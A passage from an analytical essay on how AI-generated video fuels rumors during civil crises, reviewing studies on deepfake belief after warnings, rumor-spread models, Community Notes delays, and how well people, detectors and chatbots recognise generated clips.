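The argument is weaker for a civil crisis than for ordinary political news, because pictures of a particular street on a particular evening are scarce, even if false pictures in general may be plentiful. Someone in the port city who wants to show a van hitting the crowd could spend an hour searching for a suitable old clip, and residents would probably notice that the pharmacy was missing from it. A model can start from a photograph taken that evening and generate a video of the van hitting the crowd on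 that street.

Demand for information also rises during a crisis. Simon, Altay and Mercier rely on studies of what people consume in ordinary times, when most have little interest in false stories. On the night of the riot, parents who never look at political videos urgently want to know what is happening outside the police station. The theories of Allport and Postman and of Shibutani both predict this increase. Brookings also describes demand for credible information about the Iran war as exceeding supply, with false content filling the gap. Without video, however, people might fill that gap with spoken or written rumors.

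Limited attention is a good reason to expect a ceiling on total viewing, but views of a rumor can still rise under that ceiling. A dramatic clip can draw viewers away from sports, entertainment or a police announcement, so the rumor gets more views while total viewing stays the same.

A newly generated clip may also take longer to refute because, unlike the looting video, it may have no earlier copy to find. People would then have more time to share the clip before learning it is false, so the number of posts could grow even if each viewer is no more likely to share it.

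The best-known cases offer little support for these objections, plausible as they are. The widely viewed generated clips from Iran and France showed the Burj Khalifa, Tel Aviv and the Eiffel Tower, which people anywhere can recognize and many can check. Hardly any showed an ordinary street that only residents would know. People may rarely make local fakes, or local fakes may reach a few thousand people in one city without international fact-checkers noticing them. Researchers would have to look at local groups and messaging apps to find out which is true.

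### Why noted posts are a biased sample

CONVEX and the study by Drolsbach and colleagues include only posts that somebody suspected and wrote a note about. They therefore omit generated clips that deceived everyone and those that nobody bothered to challenge.

If users write notes on one kind of video more often than the other, the sample can considerably distort the share that is generated. Suppose that 1,000 generated videos and 5,000 miscaptioned ones are circulating, so 17% are generated. If users write notes on 10% of the generated videos and 20% of the miscaptioned ones, the sample will contain 100 generated videos and 1,000 miscaptioned ones, and generated video will appear to make up 9%. If the rates are reversed, the sample will contain 200 and 500, and the share will appear to be 29%. A change in users' suspicion can therefore look like a change in what people are posting.

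Popularity also biases the sample, because the more people see a post, the more likely it is that one of them will write a note. If users tend to overlook generated clips until they have spread widely, the sample will miss the obscure ones and make generated clips look more viral than they are. Generated videos take longer to receive a first note, which is consistent with this. The bias could account for some of the 1.25 virality share, though nobody has measured how much.

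Reactions to fakes that fact-checkers have identified are biased in a similar way. Elhosary, Issaka and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating the Crisis or Misinforming the Public?*, studied 83 AI-generated visuals from the 2025 California wildfires, 39 of them videos. Of 8,300 comments on the posts, 81% treated the visuals as misinformation. But fact-checkers had flagged all 83, and some commenters learned that a visual was fake from a Community Note or another user's reply. Comments on unexposed fakes would presumably be less skeptical.

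Samples of noted posts also leave out most of what counts as rumor. They are collections of misleading posts, so they exclude reports that proved true. CONVEX also excludes posts without pictures or video. If the van clip prompted 500 text-only posts saying that the police had killed someone, the clip's largest effect on the volume of rumor would not appear in the data.

### Creating a rumor or illustrating one

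A clip can illustrate a rumor that people are already spreading or start a new one. The French riots produced a likely example of each. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) examines a generated picture of an elderly couple in their underwear near masked rioters. The picture illustrated an unconfirmed robbery, a story people could have spread without it. Lead Stories' *Eiffel Tower Did NOT Burn, Fall Down During October 2026 Protests* (2026) covers generated videos of the tower's destruction that were published while webcams showed it unharmed. Probably few people would have believed that rumor without footage.

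Researchers could begin to separate the two by looking at the order of events. They would take a random sample of all posts about a crisis, including those without notes or video, group the posts by claim, and record when each claim first appeared in words and when it first appeared in a clip. If a claim had circulated for an hour before its first clip appeared, the clip did not create it.

A better way to test whether a generated clip makes a rumor grow than looking at timing is to compare each rumor that gained a clip with one from the same crisis that had been growing equally fast but did not gain one. Timing is not enough because people are likely to make clips about rumors that are already spreading quickly, and those rumors would have more posts even if the clips had no effect.

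Suppose two rumors are circulating in the port city before 9:40, each in 40 posts an hour. One is that a van hit the crowd, and the other is that the police have cut off phone service. An hour after the van clip appears, the van rumor is in 100 posts an hour and the phone rumor in 70. The phone rumor grew by 30 without a clip, so the clip seems to have added 30 of the van rumor's 60 extra posts an hour.

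Even this figure may be too high, because the clip could have drawn attention away from the phone rumor. If both rumors would have reached 80 posts an hour without the clip, then the clip added 20 to one and took 10 from the other, so the total rose by only 10.

To measure the total volume of rumor, researchers would have to compare places instead of individual rumors. During a wave of riots across many cities, a platform could stop recommending unverified clips for an hour in randomly chosen cities. Researchers would then count the distinct rumors, posts and views in every city. If the cities where the platform kept recommending clips had more distinct rumors, the clips would probably have created some. If those cities had the same number of rumors but more posts, the clips would have amplified rumors that were already spreading.

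## How long a filmed rumor lasts

Some port city residents may still think worse of the police after everyone has stopped sharing the van clip. People can also go on sharing the clip for months as a joke that none of them believes. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for how long people believe a rumor and how long they share it.

Few studies seem to have directly measured how long people believe generated crisis rumors or how long the rumors circulate. Most of the evidence on belief comes from experiments with invented confessions and altered speeches by politicians. The evidence on circulation comes from mathematical models and a few clips whose history fact-checkers have traced.

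### Why refuted information still affects judgment

False information often keeps shaping people's judgment after they receive a clear and credible correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Even people who remember and accept the correction can reason as if the false information were partly true.

One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event, with a cause, a culprit and a sequence. A correction removes one part of the model and may put nothing in its place. People find the gap uncomfortable, so they fill it with whatever they have, including the part they were supposed to discard. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) draws on this explanation. Suppose a resident of the port city heard an ambulance at ten o'clock and then saw the van clip, which explained it. When the police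 say the clip is fake, the resident still remembers the ambulance but no longer has an explanation for it.

### Confessions that viewers knew were fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people can disregard a video they know to be fake. They ran three preregistered experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants.

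In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appears to admit to taking a bribe while someone secretly films him in a bar. The researchers made the fake by swapping one actor's face for another's. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. In the third experiment, British participants watched an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing that someone had seen her eating meat.

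Participants then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labeled "impossible to say", and explained their answers. The table shows how many judged the person guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

| Experiment | Confession masked by noise | Fake video, no warning | Fake video, specific warning | Warned viewers who thought the video was fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
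| 1 (bribe) | 12.0% | Not tested | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 2 (bribe) | 10.4% | 86.5% | 47.1% | 44.7% |
| 3 (eating meat) | Not tested | 87.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% |

In the second experiment, the last column also includes people who had read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

In the second experiment, the specific warning lowered the average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.62. The control group averaged −0.29, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. In the first experiment, though, accepting the warning made little difference. The 52 people who thought the video was fake gave an average rating of 0.87, the same as the warned group as a whole.

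Two less troubling explanations could account for part of this result. The people counted as accepting the warning seem to include some who said only that the video might be a deepfake, and someone that unsure can reasonably lean towards guilt. Carter also never existed, so participants had no real event to judge and may have treated the confession as part of a story, just as a moviegoer can think a character is guilty while knowing the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, though nothing in the participants' written explanations pointed to it.

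Participants in the experiments read the warning before the video, whereas most viewers in the port city see the clip first and learn later, if at all, that it is false. Participants also answered questions straight after watching, so the experiments show that a video can influence people despite a warning, but not that the influence lasts until the next day.

### A generated witness to a hit-and-run

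Spearing and colleagues used a scenario much more like the port city case. In each of two experiments, 1,250 adults in the UK read a briefing about a driver who had seriously injured a woman and fled. The briefing mentioned a local politician, Christian Whittaker, only as someone who had complained that the road was dangerous. Most participants then watched a synthetic eyewitness, an AI-generated woman who said in a podcast interview that she had seen Whittaker at the wheel. Half of these viewers first read that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was likely false.

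The warning again worked only partly, since warned viewers still thought Whittaker guiltier than people who had read only the briefing did. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. On viewers who got both the warning and the unflattering introduction, the video still had about half the effect it had on unwarned viewers who thought she was a doctor.

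Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants may have kept suspecting Whittaker because they knew a driver had hit someone and had no other suspect. Researchers could test this by telling one group only that the video is fake, and a second group both that it is fake and that police have arrested someone else. If the second group stopped suspecting Whittaker, responders would have a strong reason to explain what happened as well as deny the clip.

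People who read only the briefing had no reason to connect Whittaker with the crash, so almost any accusation would have raised their suspicion. A written accusation might have raised it just as much. Neither this study nor Clark and Lewandowsky's included a text version, so neither can show that video is harder to disregard than words.

### Reputations after a week

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that did follow people over several days. The communication researcher Michael Hameleers and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. Some watched an altered video in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seems to sympathize with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. In the Dutch version, the moderate politician Sybrand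 Buma gives an extreme speech against immigration.

Viewers found the altered videos much less believable than genuine ones, but they still thought worse of the politicians afterwards, especially politicians they had supported. A fact-check shown right after the video made people believe it even less but didn't restore the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had disappeared by the end of the week anyway.

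That is encouraging, but participants saw the videos only once or twice. Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice thought worse of her than those who saw it once. Someone who follows the news from the port city may see the van clip every day for a week, including in reports explaining why it is false.

In another experiment, reported in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people false evidence that an innocent politician was involved in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. A journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the harm to the politician's reputation and in some cases eliminated it. The two studies' results may differ because few viewers of the Pelosi video believed it, so a correction had little to change. Showing that a politician never took a bribe, by contrast, removes the reason for disliking them. If this explanation is right, a fact-check should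 help people who believed the van clip more than people who doubted it but found it upsetting.

### Whether video outlasts text

Most comparisons of video with text measure how many people each one deceives at the time, and they disagree.

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that video deceived people no more than audio or text. In the fall of 2020 they put an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren into a simulated news feed. It deceived 42% of people as a deepfake video, 44% as audio and 42% as text, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The same 5,724 participants later tried to tell deepfakes from real news clips. Only 21% recognized a fake in which Hillary Clinton makes an uncontroversial point about taxes, while 89% recognized one in which President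 Trump resigns. A clip can therefore fool people because its content is ordinary, and during a riot, a van speeding towards a crowd may seem ordinary.

In *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026), 982 American participants saw false stories about the disappearance of flight MH370 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, either as text alone, with an AI-generated still picture or with video. The format made no difference to how credible they found the MH370 story, but they found the Ukraine story more credible with video than as text alone. The videos were miscaptioned footage, so the experiment did not test generated video. Fact-checks reduced credibility about equally in every format.

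Video mattered much more in Dan's experiment. Fake videos damaged the politician's reputation, whether made with AI or conventional editing, but text did not. How credible people find a video may also be a poor guide to its effect on them. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 participants, a deepfake and a crudely edited video both led people to believe something false, even though participants rated both low on credibility.

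*An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing how long a filmed rumor lasts. An undergraduate with no special training made deepfakes about two Irish politicians, and the researchers asked 443 people whether they remembered the invented events. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of people who read a text version claimed to remember the event, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a better deepfake made with a paid service. The effects on political attitudes were less consistent, as one politician lost support and the other did not. Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes did not reliably have more effect than text.

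The researchers told everyone afterwards which stories were false, and a follow-up with 300 people a week later found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. This direct, personal explanation apparently worked for video as well as for text, but few people who see a false clip in a crisis will get one. Because everyone in the follow-up had received the explanation, it also can't show how long the effects of an uncorrected video would have lasted. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reports that Gillian Murphy, discussing earlier research on false memories, conceded that deepfakes might do more harm if they stay memorable for a long time.

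These studies give no good reason to assume that people believe a false video for longer than a false text. They are also weak evidence for the opposite, because Barari and colleagues' deepfakes are six years old. The higher rate of false memories for the paid service suggests that quality matters, so videos from today's models would probably be more convincing.

### From politicians to crisis footage

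Videos of politicians and confessions are only partly comparable to a video of a van and a crowd. Most people already had an opinion of Nancy Pelosi, and a week after the video they had largely returned to it. Residents of the port city also had an opinion of their police already, so their anger may fade in the same way. But nobody had an opinion before Friday about whether a van hit anyone outside the station, so they have no earlier view of that to return to.

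More information also arrives during a crisis than in an experiment. Nobody told Clark and Lewandowsky's participants what John Carter had really done. The port city will eventually have hospital figures, other recordings and perhaps an inquiry, any of which could supply the explanation that a denial lacks. The accusation against Sunil Tripathi after the Boston bombing collapsed within hours once the FBI named the real suspects. If the authorities never explain the death in custody or the events outside the station, people will have less to replace the false account with, and it could last much longer than an experiment would suggest.

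The emotions also differ, because participants in these studies received a small payment to judge strangers or public figures for a few minutes, while parents watching the van clip may fear for their own children. That fear could make the clip more memorable, or it could make parents so eager for reliable news that they quickly stop believing the clip when they get some. The experiments don't show which is more likely. They are most relevant to the invented woman with the cut forehead, who, like the podcast witness, accuses someone of a specific act. Even with a label, her video will probably leave some viewers more suspicious of the driver than they were before seeing it, at least for that evening.

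### How a rumor runs out of listeners

A rumor can stop circulating without anyone refuting it, because most people have already heard it. The mathematicians Daley and Kendall proposed a model of this in the 1960s. *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor* (Rada, Coletti and colleagues, 2020) describes their model and a simpler version by Maki and Thompson. Both models divide a population into three groups: people who have not heard the rumor, people who are spreading it, and people who know it but have stopped spreading it. The population mixes at random, so a spreader is equally likely to tell anyone.

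In the simpler version, people start spreading the rumor when they first hear it, and a spreader loses interest and stops for good after telling someone who already knows it. This is the main difference from a disease, where patients recover after a while regardless of whom they meet. In Daley and Kendall's version, when two spreaders meet, both stop, but in a large population the result is the same.

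Let x be the share of people who never hear the rumor. It follows from the rules in four steps:

1. The share who hear it is 1 − x. Apart from the person who started it, each of them heard it through one successful telling.
2. Each of them then spreads it until their first failed telling, so there is also one failure for each person who hears.
3. Successes and failures together come to 2(1 − x) tellings for every member of the population.
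4. When tellings land at random and average 2(1 − x) per person, the chance that a given person receives none is e^(−2(1 − x)). This chance must equal x.

The equation to solve is therefore:

x = e^(−2(1 − x))

One solution is x = 1, in which the rumor never starts. The other is x ≈ 0.203, so about 20% of people never hear it. As a check, if 80% of people hear the rumor, there are about 1.6 tellings per person, and e^(−1.6) is about 0.20.

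In the model, the number of spreaders grows until half the population has heard the rumor, then shrinks because a spreader is more likely to meet someone who already knows it than someone who does not. If y is the share currently spreading the rumor and x now stands for the share who have not heard it, y changes at a rate of (2x − 1)y, which is negative when x is below one half.

The 20% figure depends heavily on how easily people give up. *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour* (Duan and Ganesh, 2020) models spreaders who stop only after they have failed k times, which replaces the 2 in the equation with k + 1. If people stop after two failures instead of one, only 6% never hear the rumor, and after three failures only 2%. Video could make people more persistent in this way. A mother who is told "I know about the van" may still send the clip to the next parent, because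 people who know about the van may not have seen the clip.

### When a second clip restarts the rumor

Suppose another generated clip of the van appears on Sunday, from a different angle, and the rumor spreads again as if nobody had heard it. If people who missed the first clip are as likely as anyone else to miss the second, the share who miss both is 0.203 × 0.203, or about 4%. A third clip would bring that share below 1%. The rumor could therefore reach almost everyone even if each clip were short-lived.

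But the two rounds are unlikely to be independent, because the same people tend to miss both. Suppose that ten of 100 residents never look at social media and have no friends who do. Another ten miss the first clip by chance, so 20 miss it in all. The same ten residents without access miss the second clip, along with about one of the ten who missed the first by chance. Roughly 11 people hear neither version, almost three times as many as the calculation predicts. If a platform recommends the second clip mainly to people who watched the first, the number will be even higher.

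For the rumor to restart fully, people who have already heard it must also treat Sunday's clip as news in its own right. If they regard it as old news, the model predicts that it will barely spread. With only 20% of the population left to reach, four in five tellings go to someone who already knows the story, and 100 people who repost it will bring it to only about 34 new people before it dies out. Some viewers will treat the clip as new because a second angle looks like confirmation. Others will have learned by Sunday that the first clip was fake and will be quicker to doubt the next one.

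Random mixing is also a simplification. A few accounts drove most of the sharing of the fake Hurricane Sandy pictures, so whether a rumor restarts may depend on a few people with large followings. The 4% is best read as the result for an ideal case that real crises will seldom match, and it is based on who hears a rumor rather than who believes it.

### Clips that come back

In the Daley-Kendall model, people who stop spreading a rumor never start again, so a rumor that has ended can return only if something outside the model revives it. A video file makes revival easy because anyone who finds it can repost it without remembering the story.

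On November 25, 2026, a TikTok account posted a video of a flooded street near San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid, with a label stating that it contained AI-generated media. On November 30, a user started a rumor of a real disaster by posting the video on X with the caption "Downtown San Francisco this is just the beginning". Lead Stories checked it the next day and found no reports of such a flood from established news outlets. The label on the TikTok original did not protect people who saw the video on X. Keeping labels attached to reposted videos is a problem for platforms and model providers.

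Another clip, of a giant wave covering the front of a cargo ship, lasted much longer. An Instagram account posted it on March 14, 2026, labeled as AI-generated, with a caption giving its views as about 8.9 million within a day. Almost seven months later, on October 5, an X user posted it and wondered how people had crossed this ocean "with medieval technology". Lead Stories could not identify the original creator. Neither post tied the ship to a particular storm, so the clip is evidence that generated video can resurface, but it is not an example of a crisis rumor. The invented Ukrainian conscript, who returned to X after about nine months, is a better example of a crisis rumor.

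These cases don't show how common such returns are, because fact-checkers investigate clips that come back and have little reason to write about the ones that disappear. The cases also don't show that people kept sharing the clips in between. The ship video may have circulated quietly for months, or someone may have found it in October after everyone else had forgotten it.

Clips that show no date, place or language are probably the easiest to reuse. A clip of a ship in a storm, for example, can illustrate almost any story about the sea. The van clip shows a particular pharmacy, which makes it convincing to residents on Friday but hard to present as footage of another city a year later. It is most likely to return during the next confrontation with the same police force, perhaps on the anniversary of the death, when some viewers will take it for new footage.

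A filmed rumor should be easier to refute later, because there will be earlier copies to find, as there were when Lead Stories searched for the ship. Someone checking the van clip a year later could find the resident's original photograph, the first posts and the resident's message explaining that the picture was theirs.

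## How false clips are corrected

Anyone checking the van clip has to find out both whether a model generated it and whether a van hit anyone. The resident who took the original photograph can answer the first question, but may know nothing about what happened in the street afterwards.

The answers can come in any combination, so a correction about the clip may be right and still leave the rumor unresolved.

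### The elderly couple in Paris

A rumor from the French riots shows how this happens, although it involved still pictures instead of video. On the evening of October 17, 2026, the French news channel BFMTV was broadcasting live from the streets of Paris. Its police affairs consultant, Dominique Rizet, told viewers he had just read police information that attackers had robbed a couple aged about 80 at the Place de la République and left them almost naked. Lead Stories transcribed the segment and noted that Rizet did not claim to have seen the attack. The live pictures did not show the couple either.

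An Israeli account posted a picture of the supposed victims on X the same day, and the post was flagged as AI content, according to Summers's *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*. The caption placed the couple near the presidential palace, in a different part of the city from the square Rizet had named. Other users then shared the picture without mentioning AI, and one presented it on October 18 as a photo of police helping the couple. By the next day, a single post with one of the pictures had more than three million views, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026).

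Fact-checkers quickly established that the picture was made with AI. Lead Stories found that it contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that several AI companies embed in their tools' output, and OpenAI's verification tool confirmed that the company's software had made the image. The account's user also told the BBC that the picture was AI-generated. Summers also lists visible flaws: two heads in the background merge, and two people talking to the couple have only one pair of legs between them.

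None of this established whether anyone had attacked an elderly couple. The Paris prosecutor's office said on October 19 that it had no information supporting the story and urged caution. Two days later, Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) concluded that the image was made with AI and that no official reports confirmed such an attack, which left open whether one had occurred.

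*Rumeur ou drame avéré* (Leduc, 2026) treats both the lack of official confirmation and the AI pictures as reasons to doubt the attack. The lack of confirmation is a good reason, but the pictures are a poor one, because Rizet told the story before they appeared and someone can generate a picture of a real attack as easily as one of an imaginary attack.

Suppose a reader who has heard only Rizet's report thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack happened, and that if it did, there is a 70% chance that prosecutors will have information about it within two days. (Both figures are invented.) When the prosecutors say they have none, the probability of an attack falls to about 23%. Learning that the picture is artificial should not change that probability. A reader who had become more confident because of the picture should give up that extra confidence, but has no reason to go lower.

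EconoTimes reports that by then, far-right accounts were also adding unsupported claims about the victims' religion and the attackers' identities. Proof of the robbery would not have confirmed those claims.

### How notes on generated videos fare

Fact-checkers investigate few clips, so on X a correction is more likely to come from Community Notes. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated videos take longer than miscaptioned ones to get a first note, but that raters are more likely to reach consensus on a note about an AI-generated video.

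Raters can also agree that a note is unhelpful, in which case viewers don't see it. Raters judged 81.4% of notes on AI-generated videos helpful, compared with 71.1% for miscaptioned videos and 71.2% for edited ones. These percentages must include only notes on which raters agreed, because almost two-thirds of the AI-generated videos had no such note.

An estimated 29% of the AI-generated videos and 21% of the miscaptioned ones ended up with a helpful note. These estimates multiply the helpful shares by the rates of consensus (36.2% for AI-generated videos and 29.5% for miscaptioned ones), and they are approximate because one rate counts posts and the other counts notes. Most videos in both groups therefore never carried a visible correction, although somebody had written one.

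Chrysidis and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters agree more readily about generated videos. Current models leave flaws that anyone can check once a note points them out. Many notes also cite outside tools, which gives raters the same evidence to judge. About 53% of the notes on AI-generated videos mention AI or name a specific AI system, and some link to a chatbot's answer.

The claim's narrowness may also help. Two residents of the port city who disagree about the police can both accept that a model generated the van clip. A note on a miscaptioned video often has to explain where and when someone filmed it, and raters may find that explanation harder to separate from the political argument around the post.

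A visible note seems to discourage sharing, but only if it arrives in time. Chrysidis and colleagues cite internal tests from the Community Notes pilot, in which people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. They also cite a later analysis of the full program, which found no significant reduction in engagement with misleading posts, probably because the notes appeared too late.

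### How many views come before a note

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much the delay matters. Assume that half of a video's remaining views occur every six hours. The video then gets 50% of its views in the first six hours, 25% in the next six, and so on. In general, if half the remaining views occur every h hours, the share that has already occurred after t hours is:

1 − 2^(−t/h)

The calculation for the two kinds of video, using the median waits, has three steps:

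1. With h = 6, about 73% of the views of an AI-generated video occur before its first note at 11.3 hours. For a miscaptioned video, about 65% occur before the first note at 9.1 hours.
2. That leaves 27% and 35% of views that a note could still reach.
3. Raters reach consensus for only 36.2% and 29.5% of the videos. Multiplying gives 0.27 × 0.362 and 0.35 × 0.295, or about 10% in both cases.

At most about one view in ten could carry a note, whether the video is generated or miscaptioned. Notes on AI-generated videos start later but reach consensus more often, and these two differences almost exactly offset each other. Counting only notes that raters found helpful lowers the figures to about 8% and 7%.

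Even these figures leave out the time raters take to agree after someone writes the first note. If that took three hours, the 10% would fall to about 7%.

The result depends heavily on how quickly a video loses its audience:

| Time in which half the remaining views occur | Views before first note, AI-generated | Views before first note, miscaptioned | Most views that could carry a note, AI-generated | Most views that could carry a note, miscaptioned |
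|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 93% | 88% | 3% | 4% |
| 6 hours | 73% | 65% | 10% | 10% |
| 12 hours | 48% | 41% | 19% | 17% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 23% | 26% | 23% |

When people watch a video and quickly forget it, speed matters more than consensus, so correction works better for miscaptioned videos. It works better for generated videos if they keep an audience, because consensus then matters more. Correction works equally well for both kinds when the number of views still to come halves about every seven and a half hours.

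A civil crisis probably belongs near the top of the table or above it. The van clip appeared at 9:40 on Friday evening, and most of that night's viewers had moved on by 10:15. If the first note took the median time to appear, it would arrive just before nine on Saturday morning.

Some rumors spread later, though. A note written after eleven hours would still have come before most sharing of the fake Hurricane Sandy pictures.

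The estimate also has a weakness in using the median delay for every video. Suppose half of all videos get a first note after two hours and the other half after twenty. Under the six-hour assumption, an average of 45% of views would come after the note, compared with 28% for a video noted at the midpoint of eleven hours. The true figure could therefore exceed 10% if many notes arrive early, particularly on the most popular posts.

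The figures also don't cover videos that never received a note, or copies on TikTok and in private chats, where X's notes do not appear. During a riot, the wait for a note may be shorter because many people are watching, or longer because nobody yet knows what happened.

### Whether people notice

People write a note on a clip only after someone suspects it, so the reviewers in the crisis-video test by Liang and colleagues matter for correction as well as for deception. RA-Bench, the collection Liang and colleagues released in August 2026, contains 17,886 videos, of which 16,056 are generated and the rest genuine.

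The reviewers could label each clip real, generated or uncertain. They recognized 68.6% of clips from open models, which anyone can download, as generated, but only 52.9% of clips from closed models, which run on their developers' servers. Seedance 2.0's clips were the hardest to recognize, followed by Kling's at 45.1%. All 20 reviewers did worse on the closed models, so a few careless reviewers do not explain the gap.

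Liang and colleagues then looked for consistently convincing clips by taking those that three reviewers had all labeled real and showing them to two more. All five people were fooled by 633 generated clips, about 4% of the total. Given how often each model's output passed as real, only about 150 clips would have fooled all five if the reviewers' mistakes had been unrelated. Some clips are evidently hard for almost everyone to recognize as generated, so showing them to more people helps less than one might expect, unless one of those people knows the street or took the original photograph.

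A smaller study suggests that people also struggle to tell real video from generated video outside crises. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people without professional experience in AI or video 36 silent clips of nature, historical scenes and films, half of them real. The participants could replay each clip as often as they liked, and they were right 60% of the time.

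Accuracy varied widely with the technique:

- Participants recognized 79% of clips that a model had animated from a still image.
- They recognized 49% of clips in which a model had extended a real video beyond the edges of its frame.
- They recognized 43% of clips made from text alone.
- They correctly identified 64% of the real clips.

This result may be due more to the models than to the techniques, so it may not contradict the concern about animating real photographs. Sarfraz and colleagues used a different model for each technique, and the clips made from text came from Veo 3, a strong Google model. They also used only six clips per technique. In RA-Bench, the choice of model made a large difference.

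In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants called about 57% of the generated clips and 36% of the real ones artificial, so they answered "real" slightly more than half the time. The paper concludes that people were biased toward assuming a clip was artificial, but these averages do not support that as a general claim. The bias did appear for natural scenery, where participants mistook more than half of the real clips for AI.

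Neither study reproduces what happens on X, where one skeptical person among a million viewers may be enough to start a correction. A recognition rate of 40% would be more than enough if all those viewers looked carefully and some wrote notes, but most do neither, and in a crisis the few who write notes have many other clips to check.

### Whether software notices

If automatic detection worked reliably, false clips could be caught without waiting for a viewer to become suspicious. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors of an older design. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a generated clip as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public collections, but on RA-Bench their average for each video model was between 43.9% and 57.3%. Different detectors did best on different models, so a newsroom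 would not know which one to trust for a clip of unknown origin.

The newer detectors based on general AI models had other problems. Two versions of one detector, Skyra, seemed to do fairly well on the 633 clips that fooled all five reviewers. Their average accuracy across the two categories, generated and genuine, was 72.0% and 74.5%. When the researchers labeled the frames with numbers instead of timestamps, both scores fell to 53.7%. The pictures had not changed, so much of the earlier accuracy must have come from the way the frames were labeled. Another detector, BusterX++, recognized about 95% of the genuine clips but only about 4% of the generated ones, because it called almost everything genuine.

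Liang and colleagues simulated the changes a video goes through as people share it, and the detectors did even worse on these copies than on the original files. A copy that has reached a reporter through several chats is therefore a poor one to test, so anyone investigating the van clip should try to find the earliest upload before running a detector.

A detector can still help responders decide which of several hundred clips to examine first. But a result of "no AI detected" is very weak evidence that a clip is genuine, and responders should not publish it as confirmation.

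### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a clip is real instead of consulting a specialist tool. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, a generated video of a bombed-out airport, presented as drone footage in an Azeri-language newscast, drew almost seven million views on X. Hundreds of users asked X's chatbot, Grok, if it was real.

The Digital Forensic Research Lab, a group at the Atlantic Council that studies online influence, collected more than 300 of Grok's replies. According to Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), the answers sometimes changed from one minute to the next. Grok called the damage probably real in one reply and the video probably inauthentic in another. Two people who asked the same question a few minutes apart could have received opposite answers, each apparently from a neutral source.

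The lab's wider analysis covered more than 100,000 posts in which users asked Grok about the first three days of the war. Grok referred to Community Notes when it checked claims, which made its answers more consistent, although some still contradicted each other. A note can therefore reach people through Grok even if they never see it under the original post.

Notes can in turn draw on AI answers. Chrysidis and colleagues found that notes mentioned Grok more often than any other AI system, and that many of these notes linked to its replies. If one user asks Grok about a clip, another cites the answer in a note, and Grok then relies on the note, a single guess can look like two independent checks. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

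NPR reporters asked several other chatbots about pictures that supposedly showed the war. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image came from somewhere else, but attributed it to the wrong military operation. Claude said it could not authenticate the material, which was less satisfying but more accurate. Chatbots can also reject genuine pictures. During the Los Angeles protests, ChatGPT told users that a real photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor was fake, and people used this answer to accuse California's governor of posting a fabrication.

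Tests from 2026 are more systematic. Chrysidis and colleagues gave three general AI models about 21,700 images from X. Half were AI-generated, and half were real pictures that users had posted with misleading captions. The models had to classify each image from the picture alone.

| Model | Generated images recognized | Real images wrongly called generated | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |
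| Gemma 3 | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |

All three did better than guessing and better than the three specialized image detectors in the same test, but they were far too unreliable to settle an argument. Gemma's result may also be inflated, because the researchers had used Gemma 3 to help sort the images into categories.

Video does not appear to be easier for chatbots to judge. In tests by Liang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized only 34% of the 633 generated clips that had fooled all five reviewers. Averaging this with its accuracy on the matching real clips gave 54.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The chatbot's errors partly overlapped with the reviewers', so it was least useful for the clips on which people most needed help.

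These tests asked the models to judge a picture or clip by its appearance. A newer chatbot that can also search for earlier copies, read watermarks and compare a street with maps might do much better. Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting manipulated media, told NPR that chatbots are good at recognizing objects, such as cars or buildings typical of a place. A resident might reasonably ask one which country a street is in, then check the answer. Asking only "Is this real?" tends to produce a confident guess and combines two separate questions, how someone made the clip and whether the event happened.

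### Whether agreement will stay easy

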